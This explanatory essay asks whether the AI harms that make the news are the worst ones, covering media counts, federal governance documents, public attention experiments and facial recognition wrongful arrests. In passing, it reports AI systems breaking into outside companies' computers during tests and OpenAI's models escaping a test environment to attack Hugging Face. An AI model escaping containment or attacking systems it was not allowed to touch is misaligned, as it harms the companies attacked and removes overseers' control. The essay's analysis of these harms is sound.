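# Are the AI harms in the news the worst ones? Comparing visible harms with less visible ones

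## Which AI harms make the news and which are easy to miss

An AI harm is an injury, a loss or a violation of rights that an artificial intelligence system causes or helps to cause. Some are familiar from the news. Police have arrested the wrong person after facial recognition software, which compares a face in a picture with a database of faces, returned a false match. People have used AI to write fake news and make convincing images of events that never happened. In 2026 cyberattacks also became a familiar AI harm in the news. People used AI to carry out some of them, and in others AI systems broke into outside companies' computers during tests, though nobody had asked them to.

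Reporters cover wrongful arrests and fake news because these harms have already happened, to people whom a reporter can find and name. How easy a harm is to report has no particular connection with how large it is. Reporters have no such story to tell about a harm that nobody records, that builds up over twenty years, or that lies in the future. A government or forecaster listing AI threats will naturally start with cases in the news, and the list may therefore leave out the worst ones.

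The University of Cambridge's *Why the AI impacts ecosystem must move beyond ‘near-term’ and ‘long-term’* makes a version of this argument to researchers. Algorithmic bias and data privacy were widely recognised as serious problems only after well-publicised mistakes, such as racial bias in software that rates prisoners for parole and data breaches that followed the AI company DeepMind's work with the Royal Free Hospital in London. Responding to problems only as they become apparent gets less feasible as AI moves into more important areas of society. The essay connects this with the Collingridge dilemma, which is that a technology's effects are hard to predict before it is well developed, and by the time they are plain it is often too late to change them. It recommends studying the applications that current research could produce in the next 5 to 15 years, because they are close enough to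 foresee and not yet entrenched.

This is a good reason not to rank AI harms by how much news coverage they get. But it isn't evidence that the unreported harms are bigger than the reported ones, and someone still has to estimate the size of both.

### Visible and latent harms

A visible harm is one that the press reports widely and that people can trace to particular events and victims. A latent harm gets little notice because nobody records it, it builds up gradually, or it has not happened yet.

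Loan decisions are one example of how harm can go unrecorded. *There is a blind spot in AI research* (Crawford and Calo, 2016) contrasts rich investors, who have a right to understand the financial decisions that people and algorithms make for them, with poor loan applicants, who often never learn why a lender turned them down. An applicant who does not know that an algorithm misjudged her cannot complain about it, so there is no complaint to record. Sometimes the missing information is a company's own data. *No need to wait for the future* (Oxford Internet Institute, 2023) cites an estimate that a medium-sized data centre uses 360,000 gallons of water a day for cooling, but adds that outsiders cannot be sure of AI's full environmental impact because the necessary data are not public.

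Gradual harm is harder to picture because it may not involve any bad event. The Cambridge essay describes biased algorithms, rising unemployment and the concentration of power in technology companies combining to lock in far greater inequality than exists now. That would be an accumulative harm, one that builds up through many uses or decisions that may each look harmless on their own. The essay also gives an example of a harm still to come, in which accidents in power, water or transport systems that have come to depend on machine learning kill many people.

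It is tempting to equate visible with present and latent with future. The two distinctions come apart, as a few cases show.

| | Much noticed | Little noticed |
|---|---|---|
| **Already happening** | Wrongful arrest after a false face match | Loan refusals that nobody explains |
| **Has not happened** | Human extinction caused by AI | Inequality that becomes permanent |

For most of the past decade, the extinction entry would have belonged on the right-hand side. Then, in September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, and warned that AI might kill everyone. His warning drew more than 100 million views. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a public monitor of AI incidents (recorded events in which an AI system caused or nearly caused harm). The OECD's *Anthropic Researcher Resigns, Warns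 of Existential AI Risks* (2026) classifies the resignation as a "hazard" rather than an incident because no harm has occurred yet. Extinction doesn't fit either definition neatly, because it is widely known but nobody can trace it to an event.

### What "near-term" and "long-term" run together

Much of the argument over AI's harms has used another pair of words. Researchers speak of near-term issues, such as privacy and bias, and long-term issues, such as machines more capable than people. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, went through the published definitions and found four different things in them:

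- **Capabilities:** whether the concern is with AI systems that exist now or with much more advanced ones.
- **Impacts:** whether the effects on society are immediate or come much later.
- **Certainty:** whether people understand the problem fairly well or are speculating.
- **Extremity:** whether the concern is with effects of every size or mainly with very large ones.

All four are matters of degree, and a problem can be near-term on one and long-term on another. A single definition sometimes mixes them. Prunkl and Whittlestone cite a careers guide that defines near-term issues by when they arise and long-term issues by how advanced the AI is.

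Software that scores people for loans or parole already exists, so its capabilities are near-term, but its effects on inequality might last for generations. Prunkl and Whittlestone worry that researchers neglect the long-run effects of present systems because the topic belongs to neither the near-term nor the long-term camp. The extinction warnings of 2026 are uncertain and extreme, and they concern AI far beyond today's. But the people who give them are often thinking of the next ten years, so "long-term" is the wrong word for these warnings.

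This confusion has led people to argue past each other. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had written that superhuman AI could threaten humanity's existence. In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni responded with a survey in which experts did not expect such AI soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument did not assume it would come soon. In Prunkl and Whittlestone's reading, Etzioni and Bostrom actually disagreed about how important and how feasible it is to work on the problem today.

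Of the four dimensions, certainty and extremity conflict the most. People looking for the largest possible effects usually have to accept speculative ones, while those who insist on well-understood problems usually end up with present ones. The AI researcher Andrew Ng favored well-understood problems when he compared worrying about advanced AI with worrying about overpopulation on Mars. The Open Philanthropy Project, a funder of work on advanced AI, looked for larger effects, preferring, other things equal, developments that would affect "more people and more deeply."

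### The opposing argument

The discussion so far has considered the possibility that ordinary, reported harms draw attention away from catastrophic ones. Many people believe the opposite, that vivid stories about catastrophe draw attention away from the slower damage AI already does.

In 2016, after helping to organise a series of White House workshops on AI, Crawford and Calo argued that public debate was full of hypotheticals, above all a machine that would rule or destroy humanity, while hospitals and courtrooms were already using AI systems without agreed methods for assessing their sustained effects on people. They listed findings that they thought deserved more attention than these hypotheticals. Judges were using risk scores that wrongly flagged black defendants almost twice as often as white ones. A system for predicting which hospital patients would develop complications from pneumonia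 recommended sending patients with asthma home, although asthma puts them at high risk. The system had learned from records of people who needed further care, and patients with asthma rarely appeared in those records because the hospital had always moved them straight to intensive care.

The harm in the pneumonia case was almost bound to be latent, because the hospital's good practice kept the danger out of the data. Crawford and Calo complained that companies fix what the press finds, a complaint similar to one in the Cambridge essay. Google, for example, adjusted its image-recognition software in 2015 after the software had labelled a black couple as gorillas. Their article therefore differs less from the original argument than it appears to, because both sides distrust attention that follows publicity.

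The reply to Crawford and Calo is that the blind spot they describe comes from a lack of measurement, not from speculation about superintelligence. They call thought experiments valuable but insufficient. They recommend studying a system's effects on everyone it touches, from conception to regulation. That work requires money and access to data, and it can be done while other people think about extinction.

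The dispute resumed in May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. A few weeks later, *Nature* responded with an editorial. *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* argued that talk of an all-powerful machine spurs nations to compete for it, which brings investment to technology firms and weakens the case for regulating them. It also argued that such talk lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion and leaves other communities out.

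Price and Connelly (2023), in *Nature and the Machines*, objected first that people can worry about two things at once, and that the two are often connected. If addictive algorithms are worsening a mental health crisis, for example, every other threat becomes harder to handle. Their second objection drew on a rule from safety engineering that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. Their example was the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986. NASA's managers had aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, but the NASA engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman surveyed put it at about 1 in 100. Commercial aviation, with roughly 100,000 flights a day, has about three serious accidents a year, or around one in ten million flights. Price and Connelly suggested that rate as a very crude upper limit on the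 acceptable risk from AI that could threaten the human species.

Their rule is about what nobody may ignore, and it doesn't settle how much of a limited budget the risk should get. It also doesn't address the editorial's two complaints, neither of which depends on how likely extinction is.

In a 2023 essay for the magazine *Noema*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues argued that governments can pass only so many laws a year and that researchers and regulators have limited attention. If extinction is treated as infinitely bad, they wrote, it will outweigh everything else at any probability above zero. Pascal's wager, the argument for believing in God just in case, has the same flaw. They also pointed out that rules can conflict, since limits on the open release of AI models might help to prevent a system beyond human control but could hamper efforts to make AI transparent or to prevent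 monopolies. The present harms they wanted to put first included facial recognition and fake images, so on this point these critics of extinction talk were defending attention to harms that already make the news.

Such conflicts are real, but they do not arise everywhere. Brauner and Chan argued in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* (2023) that work on AI's current problems could help prevent extinction threats.

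Another criticism is that extinction talk serves AI companies. Executives who build the technology were among those who signed the 2023 statement. In *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) observed that these executives were the people best placed to use AI to gather power and wealth, and that the regulation they proposed would entrench them further. The three also wrote that if the signatories believed existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, they should shut down their data centres at once.

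*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest reply to the charge that talk of existential risk distracts from present harms. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Swoboda and colleagues split the charge into four supposed effects of such talk: more hype and investment, executives dominating policy debates, companies steering discussion towards the future, and politicians legislating for the future. For each, they asked whether the effect exists, whether the talk causes it, and whether it would draw attention from present harms. Investment in generative AI had grown nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT explains that more simply. California's governor had signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk, the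 opposite of the predicted pattern in legislation. They concluded that the distraction argument is largely unsupported, though they granted that some trade-offs exist.

Their evidence is weaker than their verdict suggests. Besides laws and corporate decisions up to 2024, they cite Google search trends and continued funding for AI ethics organisations as signs that interest in present harms has grown or held steady. The search and funding figures cannot show how much interest there would have been without the talk of extinction. One of the lead authors also works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk. Researchers have tested by experiment whether concern about one harm reduces concern about another.

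### How the headlines changed

Around 2018, the problems people associated with AI were mostly those on Prunkl and Whittlestone's list of near-term issues: data privacy, biased algorithms, self-driving car crashes and autonomous weapons. The people who discussed extinction were specialists and a few famous scientists.

The 2023 statement changed that for a time. Hundreds of its signatories identified themselves as AI scientists, according to the science magazine Undark, and a sitting member of Congress also signed. The same month, Geoffrey Hinton, whose research underlies much of modern AI, left Google to speak freely about its dangers. But there was not yet much public anger at the industry to build support for such a warning.

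Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compared Coxon's resignation post with earlier ones. Jan Leike's, on leaving OpenAI in May 2024, drew 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's, on leaving Anthropic in February 2026, drew about 1 million in two days. Coxon's passed 100 million within days, although what he said was not obviously new. To explain the difference, Lichtenberg pointed to growing opposition to data centres, which polls showed had become the majority view in early 2026. Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, gave more weight to events in AI itself, including an incident in which OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and attacked another AI company, Hugging Face. ABC News' *What are the top threats posed by AI* (2026) reported that about 700 AI agents took part in the attack.

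Colleagues who had stayed at Anthropic backed Coxon up, which was unusual. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) quoted Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science team, which works on getting AI systems to act as people intend. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10 percent. Within a week, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had all issued warnings, and catastrophic risk was on the front pages.

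Critics again charged that talk of AI doom distracts from existing harms. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, noted that the executives spoke up just as opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing across party lines. In Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), Timnit Gebru, an AI researcher and prominent critic of the industry, spoke of regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* (2026), blamed journalists as well, for rarely asking where the claims came from.

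Many people took Hubinger's post for marketing, since Anthropic was weeks from a stock market listing that might value it at $2 trillion. But Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) notes that influential figures in AI had held the same view for years. Coxon left two months before his shares in the company would have vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), which is decent evidence that he was sincere but tells us little about executives who keep their shares. Sincerity may not matter, however. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) accepted that people in the companies really are afraid, but argued that a decade of such talk had made those companies richer and more powerful. He could be right about that, and the warnings could still be true.

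The size of the audience doesn't help to settle the question either. Lichtenberg recalled Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's idea of an availability cascade, in which a belief comes to seem more plausible because people keep hearing it. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one. The 100 million views show only that the risk is salient, meaning that it comes readily to mind, whatever its size.

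In 2018 someone could say that the news covered small present harms and overlooked catastrophe, but the headlines of late 2026 cover wrongful arrests, fake news, cyberattacks and human extinction. Unrecorded harms are still missing, as are future harms less dramatic than extinction, and some researchers think that gradual harms are now the neglected ones.

### Four meanings of "worst"

People who disagree about which AI harm is worst may mean different things by "worst". They may be judging a harm by how many people it affects, how badly it affects each of them, whether it can be undone, or how unfairly it is distributed.

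A harm can affect more people but be less severe for each of them. Suppose one AI system takes a year of freedom from each of 1,000 people, and another wastes an hour for each of 10 million people. The second harms ten thousand times as many people, and the total time lost is slightly larger, about 1,140 years against 1,000. Most of us would still call the first one worse because it harms each person far more severely.

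The ranking can change again when we consider whether a harm is reversible. A lender can correct a mistaken refusal next month. But if thousands of such refusals determine which families own homes, and their children inherit the difference in wealth, correcting the software later will not restore what they lost. Prunkl and Whittlestone ask how the injustices that current algorithms perpetuate might have irreversible consequences for inequality. Extinction, if it happened, would rank first in the number of people harmed, severity and permanence.

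Extinction might not be the worst AI harm if we rank harms by unfairness. It would kill everyone, whereas Crawford and Calo cite studies in which the harms of some existing systems fall disproportionately on groups already at a disadvantage. Someone who believes we should help the worst-off first may therefore choose to work on AI and social justice, however likely a catastrophe is. One could answer that it is also unfair for a few companies to impose a risk of death on everybody else, and facts alone will not resolve this disagreement.

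None of the four meanings includes probability, which matters a great deal for harms that have not happened.

Testing whether the harms in the news are the worst ones therefore takes several steps. A forecaster first has to measure how much attention each harm gets, to establish which ones are neglected. The forecaster then measures how large the headline harms actually are and looks for present harms that go unreported. For future harms, the forecaster needs to trace how AI could cause them before estimating how likely they are. A policymaker needs these results to weigh a visible harm against a latent one and decide what to do, probably while much of the evidence is still missing.

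## How to measure the attention each harm gets

To find out which AI harms are neglected, a forecaster has to measure how much attention each one gets. Researchers have counted the news articles about each harm, counted the official documents that deal with each risk, and asked people which risks worry them. The results depend on the measure, and a harm that gets a lot of press can be almost absent from government documents.

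### Why the news is a skewed sample

Newspapers report what is new. Nearly 2,000 Americans die of heart disease every day, so a story about today's deaths would read much like yesterday's. Each murder or plane crash is a new story. Readers are also more likely to click on these stories, because they are about particular people with names and faces.

Our World in Data's *Does the news reflect what we die from?* (2025) compares causes of death in the United States in 2023 with the news coverage each received. It includes the 12 leading causes, plus homicide, drug overdoses and terrorism. Together, these 15 causes accounted for 76 percent of American deaths that year. To measure coverage, it counts the articles that mentioned each cause in the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the Fox News website. Heart disease and cancer caused 56 percent of the deaths studied but got 7 percent of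 the coverage. Homicide and terrorism got more than half of the coverage.

The outlets' politics made little difference to the overall pattern. Fox News mentioned homicide a bit more often and the *New York Times* mentioned terrorism more, but someone who reads both left-wing and right-wing news will still get a skewed picture.

The attention a harm gets affects how common people think it is, because people tend to judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described this habit, the availability heuristic, in 1973. They asked people whether letters such as K appear more often as the first or third letter of English words. Most people chose the first, although K is more common as the third, because it is easier to think of words by their first letter. The habit usually works well, since common things tend to be easy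 to remember, but it can mislead people when something other than frequency, such as news coverage, makes examples memorable. In 1978 Sarah Lichtenstein, Paul Slovic and colleagues found that people overestimated deaths from dramatic causes such as tornadoes and homicide, and underestimated deaths from less dramatic ones such as diabetes and stroke.

Surveys on crime fit this pattern. Our World in Data cites a 2024 poll in which 33 percent of Americans who often followed local crime news were extremely concerned about crime affecting them or their family, compared with 10 percent of those who rarely did. That could partly be because worried people read more crime news. But in 23 of 27 Gallup surveys since 1993, most Americans said there was more crime than the year before, even though crime fell a lot over that period.

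AI has had at least one similar case. In August 2025 the press reported on the suicide of Adam Raine, a teenager who had been talking to an AI chatbot. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) examined how often people searched online for "AI regulation". Searches stayed near zero in 2023, even after hundreds of experts warned that AI could cause human extinction and after an international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. They rose only when stories about AI and suicide appeared. Trippenbach and colleagues attribute this partly to the availability heuristic, because a case like Raine's leads people to think such deaths are more common than they may be.

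### How to compute an over-coverage ratio

Our World in Data compares coverage with deaths by means of a simple ratio:

over-coverage ratio = share of news coverage ÷ share of deaths

A ratio of 1 means that a cause's share of coverage equals its share of deaths. Cancer caused 27 percent of the deaths studied and got about 4 percent of the coverage in the *New York Times*, a ratio of roughly 0.15. The ratio was 43 for homicide and more than 18,000 for terrorism.

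The terrorism figure is so large mainly because terrorism caused so few deaths. Terrorists killed 16 people in the United States in 2023, or 0.0007 percent of the about 2.35 million deaths in the sample. With so few deaths, about 12 percent of the coverage is enough to produce a ratio of 18,000. If terrorists had killed 160 people and the paper had run the same articles, the ratio would have been about 1,800.

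The calculation doesn't work for harms that have not happened yet, because it would mean dividing by zero deaths. AI has not caused human extinction, so by this method even one article about extinction would be too many, which is a poor way to judge a warning. A forecaster could replace deaths with expected loss, which is the sum of each possible loss multiplied by its probability. But then the ratio would depend on estimates that the forecaster is still trying to make.

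Nobody has a full count of the AI harms that are already happening. Doctors and coroners record a cause for almost every death in the United States, but there is no comparable record of loans that software wrongly turns down. The harms also come in different units, and it is not clear how many stolen dollars or false beliefs equal one wrongful arrest. Databases of AI incidents take many of their cases from the press, so dividing news coverage by the number of incidents would largely mean comparing news coverage with itself. TIME has reported on an attempt to interpret these records with techniques from disease surveillance, where incomplete reporting is common.

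For AI, then, researchers can work out only the top half of the ratio, which is how much of the coverage each harm gets, and not how much it ought to get. Even with deaths, a ratio of 1 is not really the goal. Our World in Data says that it doesn't want newspapers to match the death statistics exactly, and that a paper full of heart disease and kidney failure would soon go out of business.

### What the counts of AI news show

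In *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos sorted AI news from six countries by type of harm. They searched a worldwide news database for English-language articles published between January 2022 and October 2024 that used any of 40 AI-related terms. They then limited the results to a list of recognised news sites and downloaded 31,252 articles, about one in six of those they wanted, because paywalls and dead links blocked the rest.

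OpenAI's model GPT-4o then picked out the articles that described some negative effect of AI. This left 12,385 articles from 105 outlets in the United States, the United Kingdom, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa. Nearly two thirds were American. The model summarised each negative effect, 36,793 in all, and assigned it to one of the 7 domains in the MIT AI Risk Repository's taxonomy. The repository's compilers created these domains by combining 56 earlier classifications, and the domains now have 24 subdomains.

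| Domain | Share of US articles | Range across the six countries |
|---|---|---|
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | 37.4% | 25.2–44.7% |
| Malicious actors and misuse | 31.1% | 31.1–38.7% |
| Discrimination and toxicity | 20.2% | 15.5–25.9% |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | 20.1% | 14.4–21.4% |
| Misinformation | 19.5% | 15.4–21.9% |
| Privacy and security | 14.4% | 14.4–18.8% |
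| Human-computer interaction | 9.2% | 6.4–10.9% |

The shares add up to more than 100 percent because one article can describe several harms.

Surprisingly, inequality, job losses and environmental damage came first in the American sample (top row). We would not expect this if the press cared only about sudden events with identifiable victims, so it counts against the simple claim that journalists ignore slow harms.

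However, the domain is very broad. It also includes the concentration of power, competition between AI developers and the failure of governments to keep up. The published shares do not separate an article about layoffs at one company from an article about a few firms gaining control of the economy. The way harms are grouped also affects how they rank. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), a wider study by the same researchers, covered 27 countries over the same period and used six categories of its own. Environmental risk was a separate category there and got the least coverage, whereas in the other study environmental damage is part of the most covered category.

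Extinction has the same problem, because the MIT taxonomy has no separate domain for it. An article about AI wiping out humanity can fall under "AI system safety", along with an article about a chatbot that gives unreliable answers. The 27-country study did have a separate category for existential risks, which came fifth of six, just above environmental risks.

Human-computer interaction is at the bottom of the table and was the least covered domain in all six countries. Its two subdomains are over-reliance on AI and the loss of human agency. One example from the articles is doctors who accept an AI system's output without checking it carefully enough. Harms like this often build up gradually, and a single case may not look like news. GPT-4o was less accurate on this domain than on any other, scoring 0.76 on a scale where 1 is perfect, against an average of 0.90. The 9.2 percent figure is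 therefore rough, but errors of that size are unlikely to explain the fourfold gap between this domain and the most covered one.

The figure is also out of date because all the data end in October 2024. The over-reliance subdomain includes emotional dependence on chatbots, and Adam Raine's case drew attention to this dependence ten months later.

The totals also hide political differences. Among American outlets that the rating site Media Bias/Fact Check places on the right, 36.1 percent of articles dealt with discrimination and toxicity, compared with 24.9 percent for outlets on the left. But the two groups often covered different harms within that category. Right-wing outlets reported that AI models were biased against conservatives, while left-wing outlets reported on mortgage software that discriminated against applicants of colour and on a woman whom police wrongly arrested when she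 was eight months pregnant.

Newer counts don't directly update the table, but they do show how coverage is changing. OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts reports into 14 themes, including synthetic media, child safety and cyberattacks, and finds that some themes are taking up a growing share of coverage while others come and go or decline. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* shows monthly media reports of AI incidents rising overall, with data up to August 2026. Both track incidents and hazards, so they are likely to miss harms that build up without any particular event.

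A rising count can also mislead, because journalists are writing more about AI in general and the number of articles about almost any harm will tend to go up. According to OECD's *AIM*, the monitor behind the 14 themes, AI incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news even though they seem to be getting more attention. A forecaster can use a harm's share of coverage to see whether it is gaining attention relative to others. Extinction's share has probably risen since Coxon's resignation in September 2026, but these counts cannot show by how much.

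### What official documents cover

Governments' attention to AI harms depends on more than the news. The MIT AI Risk Initiative and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, have used the MIT taxonomy to sort laws, regulations, standards and similar documents from CSET's archive. According to CSET, the researchers running the pilot compared five language models with six human reviewers on six documents, then chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 to classify more than 950 documents. CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026) announced an expansion to more than 1,000.

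According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative, the risks that appear in the most documents are security weaknesses in AI systems, governance failure, lack of capability or robustness, loss of privacy, and lack of transparency. Those that appear in the fewest are the welfare and rights of AI systems, interactions among many AI agents, the economic and cultural devaluation of human effort, the concentration of power, and environmental harm.

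Governance failure's place in the top five is doubtful. An older dashboard, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map*, warned that language models did not interpret "governance failure" well enough for that result to be reliable. The model also tends to find risks that are not there when a document uses a lot of governance language. Most of the documents come from the United States, mainly from the federal government, so the ranking is weak evidence about Europe or China.

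*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury et al., 2026) deals with the American bias by studying only federal documents. It counts how many of 684 documents, dated January 2020 to January 2026, mention each risk, and how many of those set out measures against it in detail.

| Risk | Documents that mention it | Documents that cover it in detail |
|---|---|---|
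| Security weaknesses in AI systems | 332 | 73 |
| Lack of capability or robustness | 261 | 71 |
| Competition between developers or states | 251 | 41 |
| Loss of privacy | 184 | 48 |
| Unfair discrimination | 87 | 37 |
| Over-reliance and unsafe use | 82 | 24 |
| Loss of human agency | 64 | 16 |
| AI pursuing its own goals against human ones | 38 | 10 |
| Environmental harm | 38 | 2 |
| Inequality and worse jobs | 36 | 7 |
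| Concentration of power | 21 | 1 |
| Devaluation of human effort | 16 | 0 |
| Interactions between many AI agents | 9 | 1 |

The order of harms in federal documents is nearly the reverse of the order in the American press. Security is the most common risk in federal documents, but privacy and security ranked second from last in the press. Socioeconomic harm ranked first in the press, but only 36 federal documents mention inequality and job quality, and only one covers the concentration of power in detail.

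Hung and colleagues suggest that officials write more about risks that fit an existing regulatory category. Privacy and computer security have established rules and specialists, whereas people disagree about who should get what, and no single agency is clearly responsible for inequality. If this is right, a harm can be in the news for years without getting much attention from government.

A low count does not prove that a harm is unregulated. The archive mostly leaves out general laws, and existing financial, health or employment law may cover an AI system without mentioning AI. The count also gives a narrow bill the same weight as a major executive order, and includes proposals that never became law. Still, *Most AI governance doesn't govern* found a similar gap on a much smaller scale, without relying on the same classifier. One person scored 21 laws, frameworks and company policies from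 0 to 3 on each of 29 risks. The average score was 0.64, and economic and societal risks were almost entirely unaddressed.

### What moves the public

Public concern is another separate matter, and people can be worried about AI when a pollster asks and still not think about it much. In June 2025 the Seismic Foundation, which campaigns on AI risk, surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries. Trippenbach and colleagues report that 60 percent were concerned about AI's effect on relationships and 57 percent about its effect on jobs. But respondents ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment.

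In October 2025 Trippenbach's team tested which messages would make people act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes, and showed them to 1,063 Americans. In each of 15 questions, people saw four messages and chose the most and the least compelling. This forces them to choose between the messages, whereas on an ordinary rating scale they can call everything important.

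Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children and then weapons of mass destruction. Messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk did worst. Existential risk came last overall, although people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth of the six.

Job loss is gradual and often involves no dramatic event, but people were still more concerned about it than about extinction. Concern seems to depend on whether people can imagine the harm happening to them or their family. But concern may not turn into political pressure. In focus groups, people cared a great deal about jobs but often saw retraining as their own responsibility.

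One reason not to rely too heavily on this test is that the people who ran it want to build support for AI regulation and were looking for messages that would help. Each theme also had only three messages, so one badly worded sentence could lower the whole theme's average. In the mental health theme, a single line about AI as a therapist lowered it sharply. The test also came almost a year before Coxon's post, so people may respond differently to warnings about extinction now.

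### Whether attention to one harm takes it from another

The argument that extinction talk distracts from present harms assumes that attention is limited, so more attention to one harm means less for another. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three experiments between February and June 2024, with 10,800 people in total. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

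Each participant in the main groups read five headlines with short introductions. One group read about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, another about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and another about AI's benefits. A control group read nothing. Depending on the study, participants then judged whether AI was capable of causing different outcomes, how likely each outcome was within ten years, and how significant it would be if it happened.

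The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and by 0.25 in the third. If the distraction argument were right, ratings of AI's capability to cause immediate harms should have fallen. Instead, they rose by 0.18 points in the first study and by 0.12 in the third, though the rise in the third was no longer statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

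One result did point towards distraction. In the second study, people who had read the extinction headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After correction, the p-value was 0.051, just above the usual 0.05 cut-off for significance. In the third study, which asked more people the same question, the difference was 0.11 points in the other direction, too small to distinguish from zero. The simple average of the two results is a drop of about 0.15 points. The experiments do not rule out a slight distraction effect, but they make a large one unlikely, at least over the few minutes such a survey lasts.

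In every group, people also thought that AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that the immediate harms were more likely. The experiment took place in mid-2024, and five headlines are much less exposure than several weeks of front-page coverage.

Psychologists had long been discussing a similar idea called the "finite pool of worry", the hypothesis that people can only worry so much, so a new fear pushes out an old one. Elke Weber applied it to climate change in 2006, citing farmers in Argentina who became more worried about the climate and less worried about politics, although the political risks had not gone away. The Covid-19 pandemic allowed a much bigger test. Darrick Evensen and colleagues reported in 2021 that concern about climate change in Britain had held up during the pandemic. In 2023 Matthew Sisco, Weber and colleagues found that worry about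 Covid did not reduce worry about climate change, but that attention to climate change fell as attention to Covid rose.

This distinction between worry and attention helps clarify the AI dispute. Someone can fairly easily worry about both bias and extinction, but a front page has room for only a few stories, and a legislature can debate only so many bills. Some of the federal measures Hung and colleagues studied took more than a year from proposal to enactment, and one took 664 days. People who fear distraction therefore have a better case about legislative time than about public concern.

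The federal documents offer a rough check on whether fear of an AI takeover was using up officials' time. If it was, they should have written about it often. Up to January 2026, only 38 of the 684 documents mentioned AI pursuing its own goals against human ones, fewer than half as many as mentioned unfair discrimination. A related category, AI systems with dangerous capabilities, appeared in 123, but it also includes misuse by people. Security, robustness and competition were far more common than either. If another subject was keeping inequality off the federal agenda, it was more likely one of these than extinction. The counts don't show what officials would have written otherwise, and they stop before the warnings of autumn 2026.

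Money is harder to trace. A foundation that cancels a grant for research on bias to pay for research on extinction takes money from work on bias, but a donor to extinction research who would never have funded work on bias does not. Total spending on each cause looks the same in both cases if other donors replace the cancelled grant, so a proper test of whether one cause takes money from the other would have to follow individual funders and see what they stopped paying for.

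## How large the headline harms have turned out to be

News coverage is a poor guide to how large a harm is, so a forecaster has to estimate the size separately. The same steps work for wrongful arrests, fake news and cyberattacks. The forecaster first writes down specifically what people feared, because a vague fear can never turn out to be wrong. The forecaster then counts the harm and compares it with a relevant total, such as the number of searches police ran or the number of people who could vote. It also helps to separate exposure from effect, since a million people can watch a fake video without any of them changing their vote. Finally, the forecaster has to ask which cases the count misses, because every count misses some.

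### Wrongful arrests after facial recognition

As feared, police have arrested innocent people because facial recognition software picked out their faces. The way a search works partly explains these arrests.

Police begin with a picture of the suspect, often a still from a security camera. The software turns the face into a list of numbers and compares that list with the lists for all the faces in a database of photographs, such as mugshots. It returns the photographs with the highest similarity scores, in ranked order. Unless someone has set a minimum score, the search produces candidates even if the suspect isn't in the database.

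The number of false candidates grows with the size of the database:

expected false matches = photographs searched × chance that two different people match

If the software wrongly matches two different people once in every million comparisons, a search of 10 million photographs will return about 10 people who had nothing to do with the crime. They will all look like the suspect, because the software selects faces by resemblance.

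A high facial recognition score is weaker evidence than it sounds. It measures how alike two pictures are, not the chance that they show the same person, and two strangers can look very alike. Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man* describes Robert Dillon, whose photograph scored 93 percent for similarity against footage of a man trying to lure a girl at a McDonald's. Dillon lived more than 300 miles away, but a restaurant employee picked his photograph out of a lineup, and police got a warrant. Prosecutors cleared him after he produced text messages indicating that he had been at work that day.

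The employee's choice did not independently confirm the software's match, because the lineup was built around that match. In *More than a dozen wrongful arrests*, Yu and Wessler of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) explain that such a lineup contains one person whom software chose for resembling the suspect and several fillers who resemble the suspect less, so witnesses naturally pick the lookalike. They attribute at least seven wrongful arrests to such lineups. In other cases, an officer simply compared the two photographs and agreed with the software.

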